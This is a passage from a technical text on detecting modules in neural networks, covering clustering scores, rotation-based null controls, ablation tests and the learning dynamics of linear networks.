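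*Clusterability in Neural Networks* comes closer to that question. The study divided each network into 12 clusters and used the normalised cut to measure how much connection weight crossed the boundaries. This measure divides the weight of the connections leaving each cluster by the total weight attached to that cluster's neurons, then adds up the resulting fractions. Dividing the sum by 12 gives the average fraction that leaves a cluster.

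As a control, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered every shuffled network. In digit classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 units and 90 per cent of their weights pruned, about 74 per cent of the weight crossed cluster boundaries, against 77 per cent after shuffling. With dropout, the figures were 70 and 77 per cent. In both conditions, each of the five networks had a lower percentage than all 50 of its shuffled copies. The difference is therefore reliable, but most of the connection weight still ran between clusters.

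Another experiment in the same study suggests that a network can beat its shuffled copies without having modules. The researchers trained networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, a task with no obvious parts. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and each beat all 50 of its shuffles. None of the 20 networks trained on 60,000 random images memorised them, and none beat all its shuffles. The researchers take this as evidence that modularity is a by-product of learning. But shuffling also destroys whatever function the network has learned, so the comparison may only show that learned weights are less haphazard than shuffled ones.

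Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether such clusters have particular functions. They built clusters from weights or from activity correlations and compared each with 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. The clusters were important to the network's performance more often than expected by chance, but they were not always more important on average than the random groups.

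### Counting clusters with a graph Laplacian

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, count the clusters in a different way. They rescale each unit's incoming weights to length one and take the absolute value of every weight. The dot products between the resulting rows form a similarity table S, this time with the diagonal kept. D is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of S, and the graph Laplacian is

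L = I − D^-1 S.

If we assign a number to every unit, multiplying by D^-1 S replaces each number with a similarity-weighted average over all the units, and multiplying by L gives the difference between each number and its average. If the layer consists of clusters with no similarity between them, we can give each cluster its own constant and averaging changes nothing, so each cluster contributes one eigenvalue of exactly zero. When the clusters are slightly connected, these eigenvalues are no longer all zero but remain close to it. Qian and colleagues sort the eigenvalues, find the largest gap between neighbours, and take the number of eigenvalues below the gap as the number of clusters. They then use the corresponding eigenvectors to assign units to clusters.

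The two private units have eigenvalues 0 and 0, which means two clusters. This method can therefore recognise a lone unit with its own role. The mixed units have eigenvalues 0 and 1, which means one cluster. Four units in two private pairs have eigenvalues 0, 0, 1 and 1.

In the main task that Qian and colleagues studied, each of four inputs fed its own output, so a modular layer should have four eigenvalues near 0 and the rest near 1. For the first hidden layer, only half of this is informative. The similarity table is built from rows with four entries, so its rank is at most four, and every eigenvalue from the fifth onwards equals 1 whether or not the layer is modular. The evidence lies in how close the first four are to zero. (The noise experiments that used this method come in a later section.)

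Taking absolute values before the dot products also ties the Laplacian method to the individual inputs, so it detects groups of units that receive different inputs but can miss groups that carry different singular modes. Suppose, again for the map with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), that half the hidden units respond to the sum of the inputs and half to their difference. Their incoming weights are proportional to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, so Lange and colleagues' input sensitivity finds two distinct clusters. The absolute values turn both into (1, 1), so the Laplacian method finds only one.

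### High scores without clusters

Q is a maximum over a vast number of possible divisions, so it can be high even when a network has no real modules. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral calculated that a ring of 100 nodes, each linked only to its two neighbours, has a Q of 0.8. They also studied graphs of 200 nodes in which every pair had a 2 per cent chance of being linked. A typical random division into seven groups would have about 8 links inside each group, but the best division has about 36 in each.

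The same illusion can arise in a linear network. Suppose the target is diag(1,1), so both modes are equally strong, and the hidden layer is wide. Unit i's incoming weights are proportional to (cos θ_i, sin θ_i), its outgoing weights are the same, and the angles θ_i are equally spaced around a circle. This is an exact minimum-weight-norm solution. The similarity of two units is |cos(θ_i − θ_j)|, which falls smoothly as the angle between them grows to 90 degrees, so no gap separates one group of units from another.

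Opposite directions count as the same, so only 180 degrees of the circle matter. If we divide these into three arcs of 60 degrees, each arc contains a third of the units. The average similarity is 2/π, or 0.637, over all pairs of units and (3/π)², or 0.912, over pairs within an arc. The share of similarity inside arcs is therefore 0.912 / (3 × 0.637) = 0.477, while the expected share is 1/3. Q is the difference, 0.144. Two equal arcs would give 0.137 and four would give 0.123, so the search finds three clusters even in a uniform layer.

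The position of the cuts is arbitrary, because turning all three by the same angle leaves Q unchanged. Davis and Sethuraman (2016), in *Consistency of modularity clustering on random geometric graphs*, proved a general result of this type. They scattered points over a continuous region and linked nearby ones, shortening the links as the number of points grew. With a limit on the number of clusters, maximising Q tends to cut the region into pieces of equal volume with as little boundary between them as possible. Without a limit, the maximum Q approaches 1.

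A task with a single mode can mislead in a different way. At minimum weight norm, every active unit's incoming weights are a multiple of one input direction, so every pair has a similarity of 1. The units look like copies because no other direction is available to them, so their similarity isn't evidence that training creates copies. The best Q is correctly 0, because a module has to differ from the units outside it. The running example passes through a similar stage when training starts from very small weights, after the network has learned the strong link and before it learns the weak one.

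Signed scores would give a worse answer here. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses a version of Q that rises with positive connections inside a cluster and falls with negative ones. This suits direct connections between recurrent units. But if we applied it to the signed similarities of a wide one-mode layer in which half the units happen to have reversed signs, we would get two clusters with a score of about 1, even though both halves contribute to the map in the same way.

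The next table gives the best Q for five very wide layers, using Lange and colleagues' normalised similarity. The last column shows the result of applying the largest-gap rule to the same similarities, with the diagonal restored.

| Hidden layer | Target | Best Q | Clusters from the Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the units private to each link | diag(3,1) | 0.50 | 2 |
| Half copies of mixed unit 1, half of mixed unit 2 | diag(3,1) | 0.17 | 1 |
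| Roles spread evenly round a circle | diag(1,1) | 0.14 | 1 |
| Randomly rotated roles | diag(3,1) | about 0.12 | 1 |
| Any roles | one mode | 0 | 1 |

The second layer has two groups of units, and the units within each group have identical roles. Unit-level modules can't be cleaner than this, yet the layer's Q is barely above that of the uniform circle because the similarity between the groups is 0.5. The Laplacian avoids the false positive on the circle but misses the two groups in the second layer, because it detects only clusters with almost no similarity between them. A Q threshold of 0.15 would sort these five layers correctly but fail on other targets, because Q also depends on the strengths of the modes. With diag(9,1), the same 45-degree mixing gives two groups with a similarity of 0.8 and a Q of 0.06, well below that of the uniform circle.

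Untrained networks are a poor baseline for the same reason. In a wide untrained layer with many inputs, the units' incoming weights are nearly at right angles, and their slight similarities show no pattern. If training then confines the weights to two equally strong modes, Q moves towards 0.14 even though no groups have formed. A weight penalty that suppresses weak modes may also raise Q this way. Lange and colleagues had expected a squared-weight penalty to leave Q unchanged, because rotating the weights does not change the penalty, but Q rose modestly. Their argument holds for rotations at fixed mode strengths, but a penalty can also change the strengths.

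### Comparing a layer with its own rotations

Specialists in community detection advise against judging Q by its size. *Community detection in networks* (2016) recommends maximising Q afresh on many randomised versions of the network and comparing the results. Deciding what to randomise is hard, and *Community detection for correlation matrices* (2013) warns that the answer depends heavily on this choice. With two of the baselines tested in *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018), significant communities appeared even in matrices generated from another null model. Under a different baseline, none of five real datasets had significant communities. Lange and colleagues acknowledge in their own work that the standard baseline for Q may not suit similarities between units, because it comes from graphs with random links.

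In a linear network, the hidden rotation from the previous section tells us what to randomise. For a trained network with n hidden units, draw a random n-by-n orthogonal matrix R, for example by filling a matrix with Gaussian numbers and making its columns perpendicular and of length one. Replace W1 by R W1 and W2 by W2 R^T, compute the new similarity table, and run the full search for the best Q. Repeat this perhaps 999 times, then calculate

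p = (1 + the number of rotated copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (1 + the number of copies).

Every copy computes the same map as the trained network and has the same mode strengths, the same sum of squared weights and the same degree of balance. Shuffling the weights preserves none of these except the sum of squares. The copies differ only in how the modes are distributed across the hidden units.

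It matters that the rotated copies keep the mode strengths, because unequal strengths bunch the units together. With diag(3,1) and random roles, half of the units have incoming weights within 30 degrees of input 1's axis, compared with a third if they were evenly spread. A researcher could mistake this bunching for a module that serves the strong link. The rotated copies show the same bunching on average, so it isn't evidence of a module.

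If training respects the symmetry and the starting weights are Gaussian, the trained network is a random draw from its family of rotated copies, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less. This holds exactly for any width and any mode strengths. Ranking the scores is also safer than counting standard deviations, because the maximum Q of randomised networks does not follow a Gaussian distribution, according to *Community detection in networks*.

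The control compares the score of each layer in the table with the scores of its rotated copies. The private groups score 0.50 and the groups of mixed units score 0.17, while their rotated copies score about 0.12. For the mixed units, the difference is clear if the layer is wide enough. The uniform circle scores 0.14, the same as its rotated copies. In the one-mode task, every copy scores 0 and p is 1, as expected when there is only one possible role.

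A low p-value shows that something favoured particular rotations, but the cause need not be training. A network that started with diagonal weights would easily produce a low p-value, so researchers should run the same test on the starting weights. In a narrow layer, a high p-value is only weak evidence that no rotations were favoured, because random rotations often produce nearly private units. Lone units don't contribute to Q, so a layer with one private unit per mode needs another score, such as how strongly each unit's incoming weights concentrate on a single mode. The random-rotation control works with any score that depends on the individual units.

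The comparison with rotated copies can't be used in the same way on an ordinary nonlinear layer, because rotating the units changes the function. It also doesn't test for subspace modules, which Saha and colleagues argue are missed when clustering by unit. A rotation moves the directions that make up these modules without destroying them, so every copy has exactly as many subspace modules as the trained network.

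## Finding modules as subspaces and testing them by ablation

Rotating a hidden layer spreads each of its functions over many units but keeps the functions separate. A wide, randomly rotated layer has no clusters of units, but its hidden activity still has one direction for the strong link of diag(3,1) and an orthogonal one for the weak link. We have to search for a change of coordinates to find such directions, then remove them and measure what the network can no longer do to show that it depends on them.

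The removal step comes from neuropsychology. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example of a double dissociation, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. In an artificial network, researchers can cause such damage deliberately by setting part of the hidden activity to zero, which they call ablation.

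### Three nested tests

Saha and colleagues multiply the hidden activity h by a square matrix M and split the result, z = Mh, into three blocks of coordinates. One block should serve function A, another should serve function B, and a residual block holds everything else. They run the search three times, with more freedom each time:

- **Reordering.** M may only shuffle the units, so each block is a set of units.
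- **Rotation.** M may be any orthogonal matrix.
- **Bounded invertible map.** M may also stretch and shear, but its condition number (its largest stretch divided by its smallest) has a limit.

Each family contains the one before it. If two functions lie along directions separated by an angle θ, a map that makes them perpendicular needs a condition number of at least cot(θ/2), which is 2.4 for 45 degrees and 11.4 for 10 degrees. The limit on the condition number in the third test therefore sets how nearly parallel two functions can be before the test fails.

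### Learning the map and scoring the damage

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues freeze the trained weights and record hidden activity on trials of both tasks. They then train M together with two linear readouts, one predicting task A's correct outputs from block A and the other predicting task B's from block B. This makes each block sufficient for its own task but doesn't directly stop block A from also containing what task B needs, which ablation tests separately.

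In the ablation, the network runs on 500 new trials per task. At every time step, the experimenters apply M, set one block to zero, apply M^-1 and let the network continue. The double-dissociation index is

DDI = the smaller intended drop in accuracy − the larger unintended drop,

or zero if that is negative. For example, if the two ablations lower their target tasks by 60 and 50 percentage points and the other tasks by 5 and 10, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

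Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes how two tasks that draw on one shared resource in different ways can appear to dissociate, because mild damage hurts one task more and severe damage hurts the other more. The index is still zero in this case, because severe damage hurts both tasks at least as much as mild damage does, which makes one of the unintended drops at least as large as one of the intended drops.

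### Results in recurrent networks

The main experiment used networks with 256 hidden units trained on 11 cognitive tasks. Some used softplus, a smooth function that brings negative sums close to zero, and others used tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Both kinds exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on every task. Saha and colleagues tried to separate two tasks with no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger.

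| Blocks made from | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by task-related activity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated coordinates | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Coordinates from an invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A learned reordering of the tanh units raised their index only to 0.08. In the softplus networks, the index fell slightly from 0.73 to 0.70, which must be due to the search, since every rotation is also an allowed invertible map.

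A second experiment used ten tanh networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Reorderings and rotations gave an index near zero for every block size tested, but an invertible map with 15 dimensions per block gave 0.28. The experimenters also fitted the single direction that best predicted each signal, motion and colour. Each direction explained about three-quarters of the variance in its signal, but ablating either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A direction can therefore carry information that the network doesn't depend on.

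All these networks are nonlinear, so the numbers don't transfer to deep linear networks. But we can calculate the results of the three tests for a linear network.

### The same tests in a linear network

At minimum weight norm, W1 = R √S V^T and W2 = U √S R^T. If we choose M = R^T (adding rows to make it square if there are more units than modes), the transformed activity is

z = R^T R √S V^T x = √S V^T x,

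because R^T R is the identity. The output is U √S z, so the hidden rotation has disappeared. For a block-diagonal task, we can choose singular modes that each stay inside one block. Every coordinate of z then receives only that block's inputs and drives only its outputs, and R^T recovers the blocks exactly. This works for every R, so the rotation test always succeeds on a modular task at minimum weight norm. The reordering test succeeds only for special choices of R.

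In the mixed network, we can remove each unit and each of the two directions in turn. The table gives the expected squared error in each output after each removal. If both outputs were always zero, the error would be 9 in output 1 and 1 in output 2.

| Removed from the mixed network | Error in output 1 | Error in output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Direction (1, −1) | 9 | 0 |
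| Direction (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Deleting either unit increases the error on output 1 more in absolute terms, but the error on output 2 more in relative terms, making it as large as if that output were zero. Because the pattern is the same for both units, there is no dissociation however we scale the errors. Ablating the two directions instead gives a complete double dissociation.

Linear networks have no accuracy score, but we can calculate a similar index by dividing each error by the error from outputting zero and capping the result at 1. The sheared network from earlier computes the same map as the other two.

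| Network | Reordering | Best rotation | Best invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sheared | 0.67 | 0.73 | 1 |

The sheared network counts as partly modular at the unit level because its first unit drives only output 1. No rotation fully separates its functions, since the two inputs produce hidden activity only 45 degrees apart.

Deleting one unit of two also does much more damage than deleting one of many. Bullinaria found that small networks can produce convincing double dissociations by accident, because single units act as modules. These effects disappeared in larger networks, but those could need tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units. In a randomly rotated layer of 100 units, deleting one removes on average only 1 per cent of each mode.

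### Masks on individual weights

An earlier causal test removes weights instead of activity. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) freeze a trained network and learn a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. They train the mask so that the network performs well on one chosen function, with a penalty for each weight kept, and the surviving weights form the module for that function. Inverting the mask deletes the module and keeps the rest of the network.

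In one experiment, a network added two separate pairs of numbers, each pair with its own inputs and outputs. With the mask for pair 1, a feedforward network scored 100 per cent on pair 1 and 1 per cent on pair 2. With the mask inverted, it scored 20 per cent on pair 1 and 94 per cent on pair 2. A recurrent network separated the pairs more cleanly, scoring 2 and 100 per cent with the inverted mask. Because the networks had learned the same operation twice, Csordás and colleagues concluded that weight sharing depends mainly on shared inputs and outputs, and less on whether the operations are similar.

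Masks can also create abilities that training did not produce, since earlier research found masks that make random networks perform well above chance. Csordás and colleagues checked for this by masking only the early or only the late layers. The masked layers generally still worked with the unmasked ones, although a very large network lost considerable accuracy when they masked its early layers.

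In a linear network with one hidden layer and a block-diagonal task, the mask test succeeds for every exact solution. In the mixed network, the two weights from input 1 and the two weights to output 1 compute 3 times input 1 by themselves, and the other four weights compute output 2. Both functions use both hidden units but share no weights, because each weight connects a hidden unit to either one input or one output. The result would be the same after any rotation or shear, so it does not show how the hidden units are organised. Masks are more informative in deeper networks, where some weights connect one hidden layer to another.

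### How easily a separating map can exist

The invertible test can succeed even when the task is not modular. In the earlier example, the map with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), both outputs use both modes. If we choose M = W2, the coordinates of z are the two outputs. Setting either coordinate to zero removes the corresponding output and leaves the other intact, which is a perfect double dissociation. At minimum weight norm, this M has a condition number of 1.73, so a reasonable limit on the condition number would not exclude it.

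The shared modes do restrict rotations, and the best rotation gives an index of 0.69 for these two outputs. They also raise the condition number that an invertible map needs. When two outputs use the same two modes equally, the required condition number is the square root of the ratio of the mode strengths, so it would be 10 for strengths of 100 and 1.

No map can erase function A and leave function B intact if some combination of A's outputs always equals some combination of B's, because erasing A would set this shared quantity to zero, while preserving B would require it to stay unchanged. This happens whenever the two functions together have fewer independent outputs than the sum of their separate counts. In the extreme case, one function includes all of the other.

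Saha and colleagues found failures of this kind in their nonlinear networks. They paired the stimulus-comparison task with a version that added a delay and with a version that required attention to only one type of input. Even with the most favourable settings, the index stayed at about 0.05 or below. In the motion-colour networks, ablating the residual block lowered accuracy on both tasks from 87 to about 72 per cent, which suggests the block contained something both tasks needed.

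So in a linear network, the invertible test mostly measures whether the two functions differ. We also learn little about training from the rotation test at minimum weight norm, because its result is the same for every R and depends only on the task.

### Which controls would help

Saha and colleagues tested whether flexibility alone could produce their results. For each motion-colour network, they compared the learned map with 100 randomly oriented maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts. The learned maps averaged 0.26, the random ones 0.001, and maps learned after shuffling the correct answers 0.01. These controls show that the split depends on the real tasks and on finding the right orientation. They can't show that training created the split, because every comparison used the trained network and changed only the map or the answers.

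The control should be a network with an untrained hidden layer. We should leave its incoming weights random but fit its output weights, because a completely untrained network has no performance to lose under ablation. Fitting the output weights is nearly always enough to solve the task exactly in a linear network with at least as many hidden units as inputs. With 100 hidden units and Gaussian weights, the activity patterns for the two inputs of diag(3,1) are typically within about 6 degrees of perpendicular, so the untrained layer would come close to passing even the rotation test.

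Untrained controls are more discriminating in nonlinear networks. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to match networks to hypothetical algorithms by swapping parts of the hidden activity between inputs. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm. In experiments, powerful nonlinear maps achieved perfect matches even in randomly initialised language models, whereas linear maps came close only after training. This supports restricting the map, but requiring it to be linear is a much weaker restriction in a linear network, because the network's outputs are already linear in its hidden activity.

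Another control compares a learned direction with the whole layer. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a linear network that copies its input to its output through three hidden units, with incoming weights (1, 0, 1) and outgoing weights (0, 2, 1). Unit 1 has no effect on the output and unit 2 is always zero, so only unit 3 carries the input to the output. Yet erasing the activity along (1, 1, 0) also reduces the output to zero, because it gives unit 2 a nonzero value that cancels unit 3's contribution.

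Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain such cases by showing that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, exactly in a linear network and approximately in general. Here (1, 1, 0) contributes 1, unit 3 contributes 1 and (1, −1, 0) contributes −1, for a total of 1. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts together push the output the other way. In a small language model judging film reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a learned direction that moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole final state did. Training that rewards larger effects tends to select such directions.

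At minimum weight norm, this cancellation can't occur within a mode, because a direction of length one contributes the mode's strength multiplied by the squared overlap between that direction and the mode's column of R, which is never negative. The three-unit network is above the minimum, since its squared weights sum to 7 when 2 would be enough. Even in that network, Makelov and colleagues note, rotating the hidden layer can exchange the roles of (1, 1, 0) and unit 3, so calling only one of them genuine is artificial.

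## What gradient descent does to individual units

Clustering scores and ablation describe a network after training. To find out whether gradient descent sorts hidden units into groups, we can follow the units from their starting weights to their final roles. In a linear network, we can do this by solving the learning equations, which are simplest when written in terms of singular modes.

### How one mode grows

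Each mode involves the whole hidden layer in two ways. Its input direction v_k produces a pattern of hidden activity, a_k = W1 v_k. A second pattern, b_k = W2^T u_k, lists how strongly each hidden unit drives the mode's output direction u_k. Saxe and colleagues rewrote gradient descent in terms of these patterns. For uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and with time in units of the learning time constant,

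da_k/dt = (s_k − a_k·b_k) b_k − the sum over other modes j of (a_k·b_j) b_j,

and b_k follows a matching equation. The first term makes a_k and b_k grow and turn towards each other until their dot product reaches the mode's strength s_k. The second term pushes the patterns of different modes apart. Once they are at right angles, this term is zero and each mode grows independently.

If a_k and b_k also point in the same direction, only their lengths a and b matter, and these behave like the chain of two weights from earlier. Let p = ab be the strength learned so far. Its growth rate is (a² + b²)(s − p). Small starting weights make a and b nearly equal, so a² + b² is 2p and

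dp/dt = 2p(s − p).

Starting from p_0, the solution is

p(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/p_0).

The curve is S-shaped. While p is tiny, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s, and near the end its distance from the final strength shrinks exponentially at the same rate. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the final strength takes 2.2/s however small p_0 is, but the wait before the rise gets longer as p_0 shrinks. In the running example, making the starting strength ten times smaller delays the strong link by 0.38 and the weak link by 1.15, so smaller starting weights spread the stages further apart.

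Random starting weights meet these conditions only approximately. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with 32 hidden units from small random weights, and its modes followed the predicted curves closely, with some delay because the modes competed at first.

### Living things, learned in stages

The canary, salmon, oak and rose illustrate this for structured data. In their *Supplementary Information*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli used seven properties: one shared by all four items, one shared by the two animals, one shared by the two plants, and one unique to each item. The table gives the strengths of the four modes, omitting an overall scale factor, and when each reaches half strength from a start of 0.0001.

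| Mode | Strength | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 1.9 |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 2.8 |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 4.6 |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 4.6 |

The network learns broad distinctions first because more of the data depends on them. Between stages it makes characteristic errors. For example, its output for "can fly" when given the salmon rises to 0.43 before falling back to zero, because the first two modes represent the salmon and the canary similarly and only the third separates them. Saxe and colleagues compare this to false beliefs that children hold for a while, such as the belief that worms have bones.

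It is tempting to imagine a group of animal units that later divides into bird units and fish units. But the stages belong to modes, and each mode is spread over the hidden layer. At time t, the incoming weights of unit i are

the sum over modes k of R_ik √p_k(t) v_k,

where R is the hidden rotation. When training ends, each p_k has reached s_k, which gives the minimum-weight-norm form from earlier.

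Suppose one of the 16 hidden units has the coefficients 0.3, −0.2, 0.25 and 0.1 for the four modes. After the first stage, its response to every item is 0.24. After the second, its response is 0.11 to animals and 0.38 to plants. At the end, its responses to the canary, salmon, oak and rose are 0.29, −0.06, 0.45 and 0.30. Its responses change at every stage, and the unit has no obvious label at the end.

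Saxe and colleagues trained two networks from different small random weights. The units in both had mixed responses, which differed between the networks even though the similarities between items were nearly identical across the two networks. In a network with four hidden layers, every layer represented all the distinctions, though with different strengths, so the stages don't belong to particular layers either.

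### Lining up before the error falls

The next table shows how the mixed network changes as it trains on diag(3,1), with both modes starting at a strength of 0.001. The last column is the normalised similarity of the two units' incoming weights, ignoring sign.

| Time | Loss | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.99 | (0.02, 0.02) | (−0.02, 0.02) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9.88 | (0.10, 0.04) | (−0.10, 0.04) | 0.76 |
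| 2 | 0.90 | (1.21, 0.16) | (−1.21, 0.16) | 0.97 |
| 3.5 | 0.23 | (1.22, 0.51) | (−1.22, 0.51) | 0.70 |
| End | 0 | (1.22, 0.71) | (−1.22, 0.71) | 0.50 |

At time 2, the units look like copies of each other with opposite signs, as they would in any one-mode task. They become less similar again as the network learns the weak mode. In the private network, the similarity is zero throughout, yet the loss falls in exactly the same way.

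Much of the alignment happens before the loss falls noticeably. By time 0.5 the similarity is 0.76, but the loss has fallen by only about 1 per cent. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this silent alignment. It occurs because the ratio between the two modes' strengths grows at a rate that depends on the task, not on the size of the starting weights. Smaller starting weights therefore delay the fall in the loss but not the alignment.

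Atanasov and colleagues mainly analysed networks with one output. If the target has strength s and the starting weights have variance σ², the weights align after a time of about 1/s, and the loss falls after about (1/s) ln(s/σ²). Training conserves W1 W1^T − W2^T W2, and W2^T W2 has rank one when there is a single output, so if the weights start small, W1 must stay close to rank one too. Each unit's incoming weights therefore end up as its own outgoing weight multiplied by the target direction.

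With several modes, alignment and fitting are separate phases only if the slowest alignment finishes before the fastest fitting begins, which requires 1/s_min to be much smaller than (1/s_max) ln(s_max/p_0). In the table above, these times are 1 and 2.7, so the phases overlap. In networks with more than one hidden layer, shrinking the starting weights delays alignment and fitting by the same factor, but alignment still came first in the simulations.

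Correlations or unequal variances among the inputs weaken the effect, because the units first line up with the wrong direction. Suppose the target is the sum of two inputs and the first has four times the variance of the second. The incoming weights initially turn towards (4, 1), 14 degrees from the first input's axis, and then have to turn to 45 degrees as the loss falls. All the units make this turn together, so it doesn't divide them into groups.

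### From saddle to saddle

A saddle is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. A network with all its weights at zero is at a saddle, and a network with small initial weights starts near that saddle. In the running example, the loss stays near 10 while the network leaves this saddle. The loss then stays near 1 around a second saddle, where the network computes diag(3,0), before falling to zero.

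Jacot and colleagues conjectured that deep linear networks with vanishingly small starting weights visit a sequence of saddles whose maps increase in rank. They proved only the first step, because the path might approach the second saddle from an unfavourable direction and because the later saddles of deeper networks are harder to analyse than the one at zero. They also trained a network with four weight matrices and hidden layers of width 100 to recover a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 3 from some of its entries. The loss showed three plateaus, as the conjecture predicts.

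Such a curve can arise whether or not the hidden units become active one at a time. Near the second saddle, the private network has one active unit, with incoming weights (1.73, 0), and one nearly silent unit. The mixed network has two equally active units, with incoming weights (1.22, 0) and (−1.22, 0), even though it could do the same job with one.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) explains why linear networks add directions and some other networks add units. In a linear network with small weights, the part of each unit's weights that lies along mode k grows as e^(s_k t). The rate s_k depends on the mode but is the same for every unit, so stronger modes outgrow weaker ones but no unit outgrows another. In the running example, if the weights start at about 0.001, the weak mode's components are still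 only around 0.01 when the strong mode's components reach order one.

In networks whose units depend on the square of their incoming weights, a weight v grows roughly as dv/dt = v², which favours whichever unit starts ahead. If two such weights start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second is only 0.08 when the first reaches 1. With linear growth, it would be 0.9. Zhang and colleagues tested the difference by adding units. Extra hidden units barely changed the loss curves of linear networks, but extra attention heads shortened the plateaus of a simplified attention model whose heads follow the v² growth. When all the modes had equal strength, the linear networks lost every plateau except the first, but the attention model kept its plateaus.

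A network's wiring can also determine which units activate at each stage of learning. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) set out to describe all the saddles, and the times of the jumps between them, in networks where each input has its own chain of weights. The hidden layer of such a network cannot be rotated, so a jump that adds an input must also activate that input's chain.

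With larger starting weights, training has no stages. Jacot and colleagues showed that if the starting variance shrinks more slowly than 1/width as a network widens, the network starts close to an exact solution and far from any saddle. Training then changes the weights only slightly, and the units largely keep the arbitrary roles they started with.

### One transformation for every unit

The unit-by-unit form of the learning equations, which Zhang and colleagues use, leads to a stronger conclusion about groups. Let w_i and c_i be the incoming and outgoing weights of unit i, and let E = G − W2 W1 be the remaining error. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance,

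dw_i/dt = E^T c_i and dc_i/dt = E w_i.

E depends on the whole network, but the same E appears in every unit's equations, which are linear in that unit's own weights. Each unit's weights at time t are therefore a matrix Φ(t) times its starting weights, and Φ(t) is the same for every unit. This also holds for gradient descent with finite steps.

If we plot each unit as a point whose coordinates are its incoming and outgoing weights, training applies a linear transformation to the whole cloud of points, stretching, flattening and rotating it. This can bunch the units around a strong mode, but it can't split a Gaussian cloud into separate clumps. Zhang and colleagues prove that a unit that starts with all its weights at zero never changes, that two units that start as copies remain copies, and, more generally, that any linear relation between units' weights persists.

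This argument applies to each training run, whereas the earlier symmetry argument applied only to averages over random starting weights. If a linear network trained by plain gradient descent ends up with separate groups of units, its starting weights already contained those groups in some form.

### When one unit starts ahead

The shared transformation still allows individual units to contribute very different amounts to the output. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, studied the smallest case, a linear network with two hidden units and one output. The task has one mode, so there is no second function for a separate module to perform. They define specialisation as one unit accounting for all the variance in the output while the other remains inactive.

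For each unit, let h be its outgoing weight and g its incoming weight along the target direction. Its contribution to the map is f = gh. Jarvis and colleagues assume that the incoming weights line up with the target early in training, as in silent alignment, so g describes them fully. The imbalance λ = h² − g² then stays constant throughout training, because it is the unit's diagonal entry of the conserved difference W2^T W2 − W1 W1^T.

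The imbalance controls how quickly a unit learns. A unit's contribution grows at the rate h² + g² multiplied by the remaining error, and h² + g² equals √(λ² + 4f²). A single unit learning a target of strength s therefore obeys

df/dt = √(λ² + 4f²) (s − f).

When λ is zero, this is the S-shaped curve again. When λ is large, the growth rate is large even at f = 0, so there is no slow start. For s = 3, a balanced unit that starts at 0.001 reaches half strength at time 1.33, while a unit with an imbalance of 4 and an incoming weight near zero reaches it at time 0.16.

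Jarvis and colleagues then define two times for each unit. The escaping time is when its contribution first exceeds a small threshold, and the hitting time is when its contribution comes within a small threshold of its final value. They count the network as specialised if the faster unit's hitting time comes before the slower unit's escaping time. As the faster unit learns, it leaves less error for the slower unit to correct, which further delays the slower unit's escape.

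Their phase diagram varies the faster unit's imbalance from 0 to 100 and the slower unit's from 0 to 20. At each point, they calculated how close the slower unit ever came to escaping. Specialisation appeared when the faster unit's imbalance was large enough relative to the slower unit's, and raising the slower unit's imbalance removed it. They describe the boundary between specialisation and its absence as a clear phase transition.

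The two-unit equations also imply that if both incoming weights start near zero, the units' contributions stay in the ratio of their imbalances throughout training. Imbalances of 4 and 0.04 give a final split of 99 to 1, and imbalances of 4 and 1 give a final split of 80 to 20. The slower unit therefore learns throughout training, although in the first case its contribution is too small to count. Since the split changes smoothly with the ratio of the imbalances, the position of the boundary depends on the threshold for counting a unit as having begun to learn.

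Jarvis and colleagues considered only output-heavy units, whose outgoing weights are larger than their incoming weights. This restriction matters because training changes a unit's incoming weights only along directions present in the error. If the incoming weights start small, these changes soon dominate and the early-alignment assumption is reasonable. If they start large and random, most of what the unit responds to may be unrelated to the task.

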